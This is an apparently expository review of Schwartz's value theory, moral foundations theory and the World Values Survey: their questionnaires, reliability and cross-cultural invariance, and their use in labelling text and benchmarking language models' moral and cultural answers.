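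Schwartz made two deliberate design choices, which Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) explain. First, respondents compare the other person with themselves, rather than themselves with the other person. This keeps their attention on the only thing they know about that person, which is what he or she values. Second, four of the six answers express similarity and two express dissimilarity, because people tend to think it is desirable to find values important, which makes finer distinctions useful on the positive side.

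A short version of the PVQ with 21 items became part of the European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples of national populations, so it reaches many people whom the studies of teachers and students missed. However, in 2008, Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz found that the 21 items could distinguish only seven values instead of ten. Hedonism, stimulation, self-direction and security remained separate, but they had to merge power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. The values in each merged pair are close together on the circle, so the result is compatible with the theory. But the answers don't support scoring all ten values separately.

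### From ten values to nineteen

Some of the ten values are very broad. The woman from the restaurant, who cares about nature, would score high on universalism, and so would someone who cares about equality but has no interest in forests. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues therefore divided the circle more finely. They looked for separate ideas within each value's definition and checked whether items expressing them had formed subgroups in earlier data, including maps of 344 samples from 83 countries.

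Two earlier findings show why finer divisions can be useful. Self-direction correlates with the personality trait of openness, but a reanalysis found that independence of thought accounted for all of the correlation and independence of action for none. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society tended to think that immigration had negative consequences, while valuing personal security did not predict this view.

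The table ranks the nineteen values by their median priority across the 49 groups that Schwartz and Cieciuch later studied. The priorities are centred scores on the six-point scale, so a positive number means a value is more important than the average value.

| Value | Goal | Median priority |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | Devotion to the welfare of one's own group | 0.79 |
| Benevolence: dependability | Being reliable and trustworthy | 0.73 |
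| Self-direction: action | Freedom to determine one's own actions | 0.60 |
| Self-direction: thought | Freedom to develop one's own ideas and abilities | 0.58 |
| Universalism: concern | Equality, justice and protection for all | 0.50 |
| Universalism: tolerance | Accepting and understanding people who are different | 0.37 |
| Security: societal | Safety and stability in society | 0.32 |
| Security: personal | Safety in one's immediate surroundings | 0.28 |
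| Hedonism | Pleasure | 0.23 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 0.08 |
| Face | Protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation | 0.05 |
| Universalism: nature | Preserving the natural environment | −0.11 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and change | −0.11 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | Not upsetting or harming others | −0.16 |
| Humility | Recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme | −0.21 |
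| Conformity: rules | Complying with rules and laws | −0.26 |
| Tradition | Preserving cultural, family or religious traditions | −0.72 |
| Power: resources | Power through wealth and other resources | −1.33 |
| Power: dominance | Power over people | −1.40 |

Face and humility are new as separate values. The SVS already had items for both, but Schwartz had counted them mainly under power and tradition.

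For the first test, Schwartz and colleagues wrote a PVQ with 57 items, three for each value, and gave it to 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. Nearly two-thirds were university students, and some of them were recruited in cafeterias or by offering a chance to win a prize. The researchers said convenience samples were sufficient because they wanted to test the structure of values, not to compare their importance across countries.

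The initial model didn't fit well enough, so the team dropped nine items, moved another from dependability to caring, and tested the revised model on the same answers. It fitted acceptably for the nine samples that used a six-point scale and slightly less well for the six that used an eleven-point scale. Choosing items after seeing the answers tends to make a model's fit look better than it is, so the result only moderately supported the nineteen values. Benevolence and universalism were also swapped from their predicted positions in all 15 samples, although in three of them the tolerance part of universalism was still next to self-direction.

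### The test in 49 groups

Schwartz and Cieciuch provided a much larger test with a revised questionnaire, the PVQ-RR, which again has three items for each of the nineteen values. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers using 32 language versions collected answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The researchers had again recruited convenience samples for their own studies. Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that this mixture makes the test stricter, because differences in age, culture and recruitment make it harder to find the same structure everywhere. But the samples also had features in common, which do not make the test stricter. For instance, all the respondents could read a questionnaire, and in many of the groups the average age was in the low twenties.

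The average alpha for the nineteen values was 0.70. Schwartz and Cieciuch used a threshold of 0.60, lower than the usual 0.70, because each value has only three items. Fifteen values met this threshold in at least 41 groups. The exceptions were independence of thought, which met it in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in four. When responses were scored for the original ten values, the average alpha was 0.76, compared with 0.61 for the SVS.

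Humility had an average alpha of 0.47. By the formula for alpha, its three items have an average correlation of only about 0.23, and it would take eight such items to reach 0.70. Schwartz and Cieciuch reply that humility is an inherently mixed value, part self-restraint and part concern for others, and that a few similar items may never capture it. They add, correctly, that the scores can still be used to make valid predictions, but those predictions will be weak. An alpha of 0.47 reduces an observed correlation to about 0.69 times its true size (the square root of 0.47), so a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.34.

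Schwartz and Cieciuch tested whether people distinguish between the values within each higher-order value. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a prescribed grouping of items fits the answers. The groupings for self-transcendence fitted in practically every group of respondents, and those for openness and conservation in more than 80 per cent. The groupings for self-enhancement fitted least well. On the strictest of the three measures of fit, separating achievement, dominance and resources gave an acceptable fit in only 22 of the 49 groups.

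The worst fits were in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Israeli Arabs, and the fit tended to be better in more developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where survival is less secure, people have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest. They also found that some of the poor fit came from pairs of items that are nearly synonymous, such as having ambitions and being successful, and are therefore closer to each other than to the third item for the same value. When they adjusted the model for such problems, it fitted in every group. Results from the SVS support the second explanation, because power and achievement were the two most distinct values in that survey, although the SVS used different methods and did not divide power in two.

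On a map that combined all 49 groups with equal weight, the nineteen values appeared around the circle in exactly the order the theory predicts. That order seems to have been corrected to match the 2012 data, which had placed benevolence next to self-direction, but the new answers are still an independent test of it.

Schwartz and Cieciuch then compared each group's map with the combined one, using a coefficient that equals 1 for a perfect match. All 49 groups scored above 0.90 on the first dimension, which separates personal from social concerns, and 40 did on the second, which separates growth from self-protection. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below 0.85 on the second, which counts as a clear mismatch. The match on this dimension was again better in more developed countries (a correlation of 0.48). Schwartz and Cieciuch think that development gives people more freedom to choose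 goals of personal growth, which would make these goals more distinct. The questionnaire may also work better in the kind of society where researchers have used it most.

### What the scores allow researchers to compare

Configural and metric invariance held across the 49 groups for self-transcendence, openness and conservation. Self-enhancement came close to metric invariance after adjustments. Researchers can therefore compare correlations across groups, with some caution about the self-enhancement values of power and achievement.

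Scalar invariance failed for all four higher-order values. When Schwartz and Cieciuch forced the items' intercepts to be equal across groups, a standard index of fit fell by between 0.07 and 0.12, more than the 0.01 they had allowed. They conclude that researchers should not compare average scores across these groups, so they give no national norms. They add that scalar invariance may hold within smaller sets of countries, which researchers can test, and that less strict tests are available. The eight-country study described earlier supports both points.

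They also say that metric invariance is enough to compare the rank order of values between groups. This is doubtful, because ranks also depend on starting points. In a group whose scores equal the medians in the table, protecting nature ranks twelfth of nineteen. If a mild translation raises the group's answers to the nature items by 0.5, nature's centred score rises to 0.37 and all the others fall by about 0.03. This moves nature to sixth place, although nobody's values have changed.

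Only a very large translation error could explain why the two power values are more than two points below caring. The order in the middle of the table is less reliable, because achievement and face are only 0.03 apart. The ranking also resembles the one that Schwartz and Anat Bardi found with the SVS in 62 countries, which matters for the later question of whether shared values could guide a machine.

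### The nineteen values in China

*The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 who completed a new Chinese translation of the PVQ-RR. More than half were under 18 and completed it in class. The reliabilities were similar to those in the 49 groups, averaging 0.69, and humility's was again 0.47. Scalar invariance held between men and women, so their averages can be compared, but it failed between age groups.

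Earlier evidence on the circle in China had been mixed. One reanalysis found that the circle fit poorly in five of six samples, while a later study of 10,652 students supported the original ten-value structure. Wang and colleagues found the four higher-order values opposite one another, as the theory predicts, but some of the nineteen values were out of place. Dependability appeared between self-enhancement and conservation, on the other side of the circle from caring. Both kinds of security were close to universalism.

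Wang and colleagues explain the link between dependability and achievement by saying that people in China need a reputation for integrity to succeed, and that being trustworthy means fulfilling the duties of one's role. They offered this interpretation after seeing the result, and dependability had an alpha of only 0.55, so chance may have played a part. But an earlier Chinese study also found a strong correlation between the two values. If the link is real, a high dependability score may reflect loyalty to friends in one country and ambition in another. A system that assumed the standard circle would then draw the wrong conclusions about a person's other values.

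Societal security ranked first in the Chinese sample, followed by caring, then protecting nature, with the power values last. Dependability, which is second in the table of medians, came twelfth. Wang and colleagues attribute the high rank of societal security to patriotism, the importance of social order in Chinese culture and the COVID-19 pandemic. However, in the earlier Chinese study of 2,569 people, societal security ranked fourth and following rules ranked first, compared with fourteenth in the new study. Chinese values could have changed that much in a few years, but the earlier study also used an older version of the questionnaire and a different sample.

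## Moral foundations theory and its questionnaires

Moral foundations theory covers only morality, whereas Schwartz's values also include pleasure, success and other goals that people don't usually think of as moral. According to the theory, people everywhere are born ready to feel quick approval or disapproval of certain kinds of behaviour, such as cruelty and cheating, and every culture builds its own moral code on these reactions. Each kind of reaction is called a foundation, and the theory now has six: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

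### How Haidt and Joseph compiled the list

In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) took their candidates from five earlier works. Two were about what all societies share: Donald Brown's catalogue of human universals and Alan Fiske's theory of social relationships. Two were about how cultures differ: Schwartz and Bilsky's 1990 article on values, and an article by the anthropologist Richard Shweder and colleagues on the moral languages people use around the world. In the fifth, the primatologist Frans de Waal described the building blocks of morality in other primates. Haidt and Joseph listed the social situations that, according to each work, people or chimpanzees judge as good or bad, then counted how many of the works each situation appeared in.

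Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. Haidt and Joseph added purity on the basis of their own and others' research, noting that many religions have detailed rules about food, sex and corpses. They also gave each of the four an evolutionary origin. For example, mothers who noticed their children's distress raised more surviving children, and baby seals and starving strangers on television now trigger the same evolved reaction.

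The list started with four foundations. The 2004 article described loyalty as a virtue connected with hierarchy, and a footnote named an "ingroup" module as the best candidate for a fifth foundation. *When morality opposes justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) treated ingroup/loyalty as a foundation alongside authority and purity. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) later credited the 2004 article with all five.

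Schwartz and Bilsky's article was one of the five works, so the foundations and Schwartz's values are not independent lists. Their agreement on respect for authority, for example, is weaker evidence than it looks. Haidt had also worked with Fiske and Shweder. Without Schwartz and Bilsky's article, the three winners would still have been the same, because the other four works all mentioned them. The bigger weakness is the small sample, since five other works might have produced different winners.

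Graham and colleagues later proposed criteria for deciding what counts as a foundation. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, list them as follows:

- People commonly use the concern to judge behaviour that doesn't affect them personally.
- It produces automatic emotional reactions.
- It is widespread across cultures, though it needn't be universal.
- There is evidence that people are innately prepared to acquire it.
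- A well-supported evolutionary explanation already exists.

The last criterion makes it harder to add a foundation and invent an evolutionary story for it afterwards. But the criteria came nine years after the original list, so Haidt and Joseph can't have used them to choose it. Graham and colleagues expected the list to change, and said there might be "74, or perhaps 122, or 27, or maybe only 5" foundations. Atari and Haidt wrote an essay for the British team of the World Values Survey, *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, which mentions liberty and property as further domains they are exploring.

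### The first questionnaire

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has 30 items, six for each of five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For half the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. One such consideration is whether some people were treated differently from others. For the other half, they agree or disagree with a judgment, such as that people shouldn't do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed.

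The scores correlate sensibly with other measures. People who score high on care tend to score high on empathy, and people who score high on authority tend to respect tradition. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, while conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers have replicated this finding many times, and it made the theory popular as an account of political disagreement.

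The MFQ's care and fairness scales have poor reliability. When Atari and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 840 people in the United States and India, alpha was 0.66 for care, 0.64 for fairness, 0.79 for loyalty, 0.78 for authority and 0.86 for purity. With six items, an alpha of 0.64 means an average correlation between items of about 0.23, the same as for the three humility items in Schwartz's questionnaire. In less Western populations, loyalty and authority usually fall below 0.70 as well.

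The structure is also unstable. Atari and colleagues cite a test of a 20-item short form with students in 27 countries, which the researchers split into three sets of nine. The five-factor model failed in every country in the first set because it estimated at least one correlation between two foundations to be greater than 1. Such a correlation is impossible, and an estimate like this usually means that the model separates factors that the answers don't distinguish. When the researchers pooled the answers from these countries and looked for a better arrangement of five factors, only 10 of the 20 items were most closely related to the foundation they were meant to measure. Four of the five factors consisted mainly of items in a single question format, so people's answers depended partly on whether an item asked about relevance or agreement.

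This revised model ran properly in six of the next nine countries but in only two of the last nine. Even in those six, it fitted badly when the researchers required invariance across countries. The fit index, which researchers often want to be at least 0.95, was 0.87 when the structure had to be the same in each country, 0.82 when the loadings also had to be equal, and 0.62 when the intercepts did too.

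Doğruyol and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019). They also used the short form, in 30 societies, and found the same five factors in both WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD cultures.

Doğruyol and colleagues compared two broad groups of societies, while the 27-country study tested whether the model worked in each country separately. Atari and colleagues criticise the two-way division because societies vary by degree in how WEIRD they are. Combining countries can hide differences within each group, but it also produces larger samples, which make a complicated model easier to estimate. No sample in the 27-country study had more than 411 people. Its researchers also had to present the items in a fixed order, which may have raised correlations between neighbouring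 items.

The results conflict less than the conclusions do. Doğruyol and colleagues found that the items' loadings differed between the two groups, so they had evidence of configural but not metric invariance. Even given the favourable result, researchers can't safely compare average scores between Western and non-Western countries, or how those scores correlate with other variables.

### Splitting fairness

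Suppose the waiters at a restaurant have to divide the evening's tips. One thinks everyone should get the same amount, and another thinks those who served more tables should get more. Both care about fairness and could get the same fairness score on the first MFQ.

Atari and colleagues therefore replaced fairness with two foundations. Equality covers intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality covers intuitions about rewarding people according to merit or contribution. They are separate scales, so a person can score high on both. In the main study for the new questionnaire, the correlation between them averaged 0.21 and ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

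This is good evidence that a single fairness score mixes equality and proportionality. It doesn't show that either one meets the criteria for a foundation, because adults' answers can't establish that people are innately prepared to acquire it.

### From 116 items to 36

The new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, uses one format throughout. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them or their opinions, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). Atari and colleagues wrote 116 items and reduced them in four rounds.

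| Respondents | Items before | Items after |
|---|---|---|
| 840 people in India and the United States | 116 | 90 |
| 971 people in India, Iran and the United States | 90 | 71 |
| 1,549 people in China, Ecuador and the United States | 71 | 50 |
| 3,902 people in 19 other nations | 50 | 36 |

The researchers dropped items if nearly everyone rated them very high or very low, if they loaded weakly on their foundation, or if they repeated other items. In the third round they also added a loyalty item. They included Iran because the first MFQ had worked especially badly there, and chose China, Ecuador and the United States because they are culturally far apart.

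Item selection changed what the equality scale measures. Atari and colleagues list a draft item stating that everyone should have equal opportunities in life, which Americans in the first round rated 4.30 out of 5 on average. They rated the statement that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money only 2.43. Of these two, only the second was kept, and all six of the final equality items are about equal money, rewards or resources. Someone who wants equal rights and opportunities but doesn't mind unequal incomes would get a low equality score, and an AI system that took the scale's name literally would misunderstand that person.

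In the first round, the researchers also dropped draft items saying that people or regions should receive resources according to their needs. A third waiter might think that a colleague with a sick child should get the largest share of the tips, and neither fairness scale has an item for that view.

### The test in 19 nations

For the main study, Atari and colleagues used an online survey company to recruit about 205 people in each nation, balanced by age, gender and political orientation. This sample is broader than the student sample in the 27-country study, but it still excludes people without internet access.

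The new scales are much more reliable. The table gives the average omega for each foundation across the 19 nations, and the share of item starting points that differed between nations. Atari and colleagues used the alignment method, which tolerates small differences between groups and counts the large ones. A common rule is that researchers can compare averages if no more than 25 per cent of the starting points differ.

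| Foundation | Average omega | Starting points that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.90 | 5.3% |
| Equality | 0.89 | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | 0.83 | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | 0.89 | 24.6% |
| Authority | 0.86 | 16.7% |
| Purity | 0.82 | 39.5% |

Five foundations passed, loyalty only narrowly. Each foundation has 114 starting points, one for each of its six items in each of the 19 nations. For loyalty, 28 of these differed, the most the limit allows.

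Purity clearly failed, with 45 of 114 estimates flagged. Argentina and Chile account for only 10 of the 45, although Atari and colleagues attribute most of the problem to them. Without those two countries, the share would still be 34 per cent if the other estimates stayed the same. The worst item compares the body to a temple with something sacred inside.

This is awkward because nations also appear to differ most on purity. The average purity score was 4.19 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland, a gap of 1.68 points on a five-point scale. Purity's correlation with cultural distance from the United States was 0.43, compared with 0.25 or less for the other foundations. Differences in how people understand the items probably can't explain the whole gap between Egypt and Ireland, but they make its true size uncertain.

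Raw averages can also hide differences in the relative importance of a foundation, which centring helps to reveal. Japan had the lowest score on every foundation except purity, so Japanese respondents may have avoided high ratings. Their raw purity score was 2.63, almost the same as Ireland's. But Japan's average over all six foundations was 2.73 and Ireland's was 3.33, so purity was 0.10 below average in Japan and 0.82 below in Ireland.

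The items also fit the six factors less well than the reliabilities suggest. Eleven of the 36 items had average loadings on their own foundation below 0.40, the minimum that Boateng and colleagues suggest. An item about team members' loyalty to each other loaded 0.10 on loyalty and 0.36 on authority. Atari and colleagues reasonably wanted to cover each foundation broadly, but a foundation's score then depends partly on attitudes that belong to other foundations.

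Earlier work on the theory had sorted the foundations into two clusters. Care and fairness were "individualizing", because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity were "binding", because they hold groups together. In 16 of the 19 nations, Atari and colleagues found a single connected cluster. Ireland and New Zealand had two, with care and equality in one and everything else in the other. Peru also had two, but equality was in the same cluster as purity. The individualizing-binding division seems to describe the United States and a few similar countries better than it describes people in general.

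Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, reached a similar conclusion in Ghana. They reanalysed MFQ-2 answers from 1,049 trainee teachers at one university and found support for the six foundations as separate factors, but only weak support for the two larger groups. They call their sample representative of the population, which is hard to accept for a convenience sample of students in one profession. Still, their result extends support for the six factors to a country that Atari and colleagues did not include when developing the questionnaire. They also cite a Turkish study that supports the six factors, and a British and American one that splits loyalty into loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's nation.

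### Is purity a kind of harm?

The psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think morality has one foundation. In their theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act to be wrong when they perceive someone intentionally harming a vulnerable victim. On their account, loyalty, authority and purity matter to people because they see disloyalty, disobedience and impurity as harmful.

Haidt and Joseph offer evidence against this from interviews with American students. The students felt disgust at stories such as one about eating a dead pet dog, but struggled to explain what was wrong. Haidt thinks the disgust came first, and any harm the students mentioned was a justification they made up afterwards. Gray and his colleagues reply that people perceive harm just as quickly and intuitively. Gray and Jonathan Keeney also found in 2015 that the purity stories in earlier research were stranger and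 less serious than the harm stories. Those differences, rather than a separate psychological mechanism for purity, may explain why people reacted to them differently.

Haidt and his colleagues point to studies in which purity and harm have different effects, and complain that their critics change the meaning of harm to suit the case. If harm requires damage that an observer could confirm, many people condemn harmless acts. If it includes anything the person judging perceives as harm, then someone who condemns casual sex because they think it damages the soul is condemning harm. The second definition makes the critics' theory fit such cases, but very little evidence could then count against it.

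The dispute matters less for labelling text than for psychology. Even if all moral judgment is about harm, a label that distinguishes damage to the soul from damage to the body is still useful.

### Morality as cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry agrees with Haidt that morality has several parts, but derives them from the kinds of cooperation that evolutionary biologists and game theorists have described. He gets seven: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for moral judgments of these behaviours in ethnographic records of 60 societies. They found 962, of which 961 were positive.

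Curry's list has an advantage over Haidt and Joseph's because a theory determines what belongs on it. It separates family from group, which moral foundations theory combines, and includes property, which Atari and Haidt are now considering. It doesn't include purity as such. The ethnographic study is strong evidence that people widely approve of the seven behaviours, but the researchers searched only for those seven, so it can't show that morality contains nothing else. The many religious rules about food and the body are a reason to doubt that the list is complete.

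### Are the foundations innate, and do they explain politics?

In 2011, Christopher Suhler and the philosopher Patricia Churchland argued that moral foundations theory lacked good evidence for innate mental modules. Graham and colleagues answer that they use "innate" to mean organised before experience, not fixed. They compare the mind to a book whose first draft comes from the genes and is then revised by experience. They also say people can accept the theory without believing in modules.

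Their main illustration is an experiment with young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. After watching one video of an adult monkey reacting fearfully to a plastic snake, the young monkeys were afraid of it too. A similar video with flowers had no effect. This suggests that the monkeys were prepared to learn a fear of snakes, though they still had to learn it.

This shows that prepared learning exists and makes it plausible that something similar happens in morality, but it isn't evidence for any particular foundation. The weaker definition of "innate" also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any cultural difference could result from revising the first draft.

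Haidt's account suggests that people become liberal or conservative partly because of their moral intuitions. But in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith (2019) used repeated surveys of the same people and found that political views predicted later foundation scores. Smith, Hatemi and others had earlier reported that people's scores changed considerably over time, and had found little evidence that the scores were heritable.

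Poor measurement may account for part of this. If a scale has a reliability of 0.64 and nobody's morality changes, scores at two different times will still correlate at only about 0.64. Random error also makes heritability look lower than it is. Still, the results count against treating MFQ scores as a stable starting point from which political opinions follow. A developer who used the scores as a prior for a person's morality might actually be estimating their politics.

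### Labelling moral text

AI researchers have used the foundations mostly as labels. In 2009, Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek published the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which lists words connected with each foundation, so that a program can count how often a text uses them. Counting takes little computation and is easy to check, but it ignores context. For example, a program would count "killed" the same way in a report of a murder and in a comment that a joke "killed".

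Classifiers learn from whole passages that people have labelled. Hoover and colleagues (2020) collected 35,108 tweets for *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* and had at least three trained annotators label each one. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager and colleagues, 2022) has 16,123 comments and already separates equality from proportionality. Researchers can't simply combine the two collections, because a tweet labelled "fairness" could belong to either of the newer categories.

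Two papers by Maciej Skorski and Alina Landowska show how much the results depend on the treatment of human labels. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) found that general-purpose language models missed a lot of moral content and did worse than smaller models trained for the task. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 texts, with over 250,000 labels from nearly 700 annotators, and allowed for errors by any annotator. The models typically ranked among the best quarter of annotators and missed less moral content than people did. The two papers did not test identical models, but the scoring probably explains part of the difference, because a model that correctly detects a foundation can be marked wrong when annotators often overlook it.

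### Giving the questionnaire to language models

Abdulhai and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave the first MFQ to versions of GPT-3 and PaLM that developers have long since replaced. They compared the answers with those of human groups, including American liberals and conservatives. The models had recognisable moral profiles, which the researchers could change by altering the prompt. Prompts chosen to bring out a particular foundation also changed how much a model donated in a charity task. The scores therefore had some connection to the models' behaviour, but they described a model with a particular prompt, not the model alone.

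A model can also answer a questionnaire consistently but judge specific cases by different standards. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes and colleagues, 2024) compared the MFQ answers of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 with their ratings of short scenes in which someone breaks a moral rule. Both models were reasonably consistent within each test, but their abstract answers often contradicted their judgments of the scenes. Researchers who want to predict how a model will judge specific situations should therefore test it on such situations.

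More recent studies use the MFQ-2. Meltem Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave it to four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, in eight languages, and found that the answers varied with the language. The models may have learned different values from texts in different languages. The translations may also differ in strength, as in the example of the two towns. A change in a model's average would be consistent with either explanation.

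In *Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Simon Münker (2025) asked whether models can reproduce the moral differences between 19 cultures. The models made the cultures look more alike than the human answers do, and larger models were not consistently better. This is a reason for caution about using models in place of survey respondents. But part of what the models failed to reproduce may be differences in how people use a rating scale. A model could rank the six foundations exactly as Japanese respondents do and still look wrong on nearly all of them, because it doesn't avoid high ratings as they do. Comparing centred scores as well as raw ones would help distinguish errors in scale use from errors in moral priorities.

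The wording of the MFQ-2 also makes a language model's answers hard to interpret. Atari and colleagues included many items about emotions because, in moral foundations theory, moral judgments start as feelings. Respondents rate whether it pains them to see someone's needs ignored, or whether they feel good when cheaters get caught. A person can answer by remembering such occasions, but a language model's answer might reflect how people usually respond, how its developers trained it to talk about feelings, or how it would judge a cheater, and the rating alone doesn't show which.

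## The World Values Survey as a benchmark for language models

Since 1981, researchers for the World Values Survey have asked samples of national populations about religion, family, authority, trust and much else. Political scientists have looked for value dimensions in the answers afterwards, instead of starting from a list of values. Many of the questions are about attitudes, for example towards abortion, rather than values. AI researchers use the survey because they can estimate from its national samples how a whole country would answer, which they can't do from samples of teachers and students.

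### From national samples to a map

The World Values Survey has had seven waves, the latest from 2017 to 2022. The first data release for that wave (2020) covered 77 countries and societies and more than 129,000 people, including surveys run with the European Values Study. The survey set a minimum effective sample of 1,200 people per country, with 1,000 for countries of under two million and 1,500 for large, diverse ones such as China. The effective sample is the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. With an effective sample of 1,200, an estimate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points.

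National teams in the World Values Survey choose their own methods. The New Zealand team drew names from the electoral roll and posted the questionnaire, while many other teams send interviewers. People may be franker about homosexuality on paper than in front of an interviewer, so part of a difference between two countries' answers could be due to the survey method.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the survey to two dimensions using ten indicators, which *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists. The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Respondents score as more traditional if they say that God is very important in their lives, that abortion is never justifiable, that they are very proud of their nationality, that more respect for authority would be good, or that it is more important for children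 to learn obedience and religious faith than independence and determination.

The second dimension runs from survival to self-expression values. Respondents are closer to the survival end if they put security before having a say in public decisions, say they are unhappy, wouldn't sign a petition, reject homosexuality, or think one can't be too careful with other people. Factor analysis gives each respondent a score on both dimensions. A country's position on the map is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

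Some of these indicators aren't values in Schwartz's sense. Happiness is a state, trust is partly a belief about other people, and signing petitions is a behavior. The map includes them because they correlate with the other answers.

These two dimensions describe differences between countries much better than differences between people, although the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) claims that human belief systems "boil down to" them. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Inglehart reported that the two dimensions explain 71 per cent of the variation among societies. When Yan Tao and colleagues extracted two dimensions from 393,536 individual responses in 2024, those dimensions explained only 39 per cent of the variation. Averaging the answers of a thousand people cancels out much of the difference between them. The position of someone's country on the map therefore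 gives a system only a weak prior for that person's answers.

### The dispute over measurement invariance

In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods argued that value dimensions from the survey are not comparable across most countries. In 2018, Boris Sokolov tested Welzel's index of emancipative values, a later measure related to the self-expression dimension that covers autonomy, equality, choice and voice. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues report in *GYROval* (2026) that Sokolov found no measurement invariance for the index across countries or cultural zones. Only the part about choice, which includes items on abortion and homosexuality, worked equivalently across countries.

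Welzel and colleagues replied in 2021 that methodologists overstate the problem and misunderstand its causes. Their argument is partly arithmetical. If 3 per cent of a country accepts homosexuality and 50 per cent accepts divorce, the correlation between yes-or-no answers to the two questions can't exceed 0.18, even if everyone in the 3 per cent also accepts divorce. In a country where half the population accepts each, it could reach 1. An invariance test would detect the different correlations, although people in both countries may understand the questions in the same way. Welzel and colleagues also argue that the index still relates to other features of countries as it should.

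Bart Meuleman and colleagues answered in 2022 that ignoring failures of invariance distorts researchers' conclusions. The arithmetic shows that a failed test needn't mean people misunderstood the questions, but not that the averages are comparable. Researchers who place a language model on the map face the same problem. They can avoid part of it by comparing answers to single questions, though a mistranslated question would still mislead them.

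### Comparing a model with a country

One of the survey's statements is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. Respondents answer from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Suppose a researcher asks a model to rate the statement in 100 separate conversations and gets the following invented results.

| Answer | People in the country | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
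| 2 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 80% |
| 4 | 30% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% |

Both averages are 3.0, so a measure that compares averages, such as the squared difference, gives a distance of zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole distributions. If *p* is the model's share for an answer and *q* is the people's share, it is

D = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*) = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.89.

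Answers that the model never gives add nothing to the divergence. For comparison, Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found average divergences between countries from 0.07 for the United States and Britain to 0.44 for Germany and Iran. So the imaginary model matches the country perfectly on one measure but is about twice as far from it on the other as Germans are from Iranians, because the country is divided about work and the model almost always gives the middle answer.

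Two earlier projects popularized such comparisons. In 2023, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international surveys. They measured similarity with the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure related to the divergence above. By default, their model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country brought its answers closer to that country's, but gaps remained.

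Tao and colleagues put the ten map questions to five OpenAI models and plotted the results alongside those of 107 countries. The models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They tried ten ways of describing the respondent, such as "an average human being", but asked each version only once, with the models' randomness set to zero. They called for more systematic tests of prompt wording, which several researchers have since carried out.

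### Prompting, decoding and language

Libovický varied how he obtained answers from four small open models. He asked them 143 questions in English, German and Czech, and compared their answers with survey data from the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. He left out questions about income, health and personal experience, and replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life" so that the models would refuse less often. He gave each model the whole questionnaire in one conversation and treated that conversation as one respondent.

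In one version the model gave only a number, and in the other it reasoned step by step first. He also compared greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, with sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability. The table shows the mean squared difference from American averages when he asked in English, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
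|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

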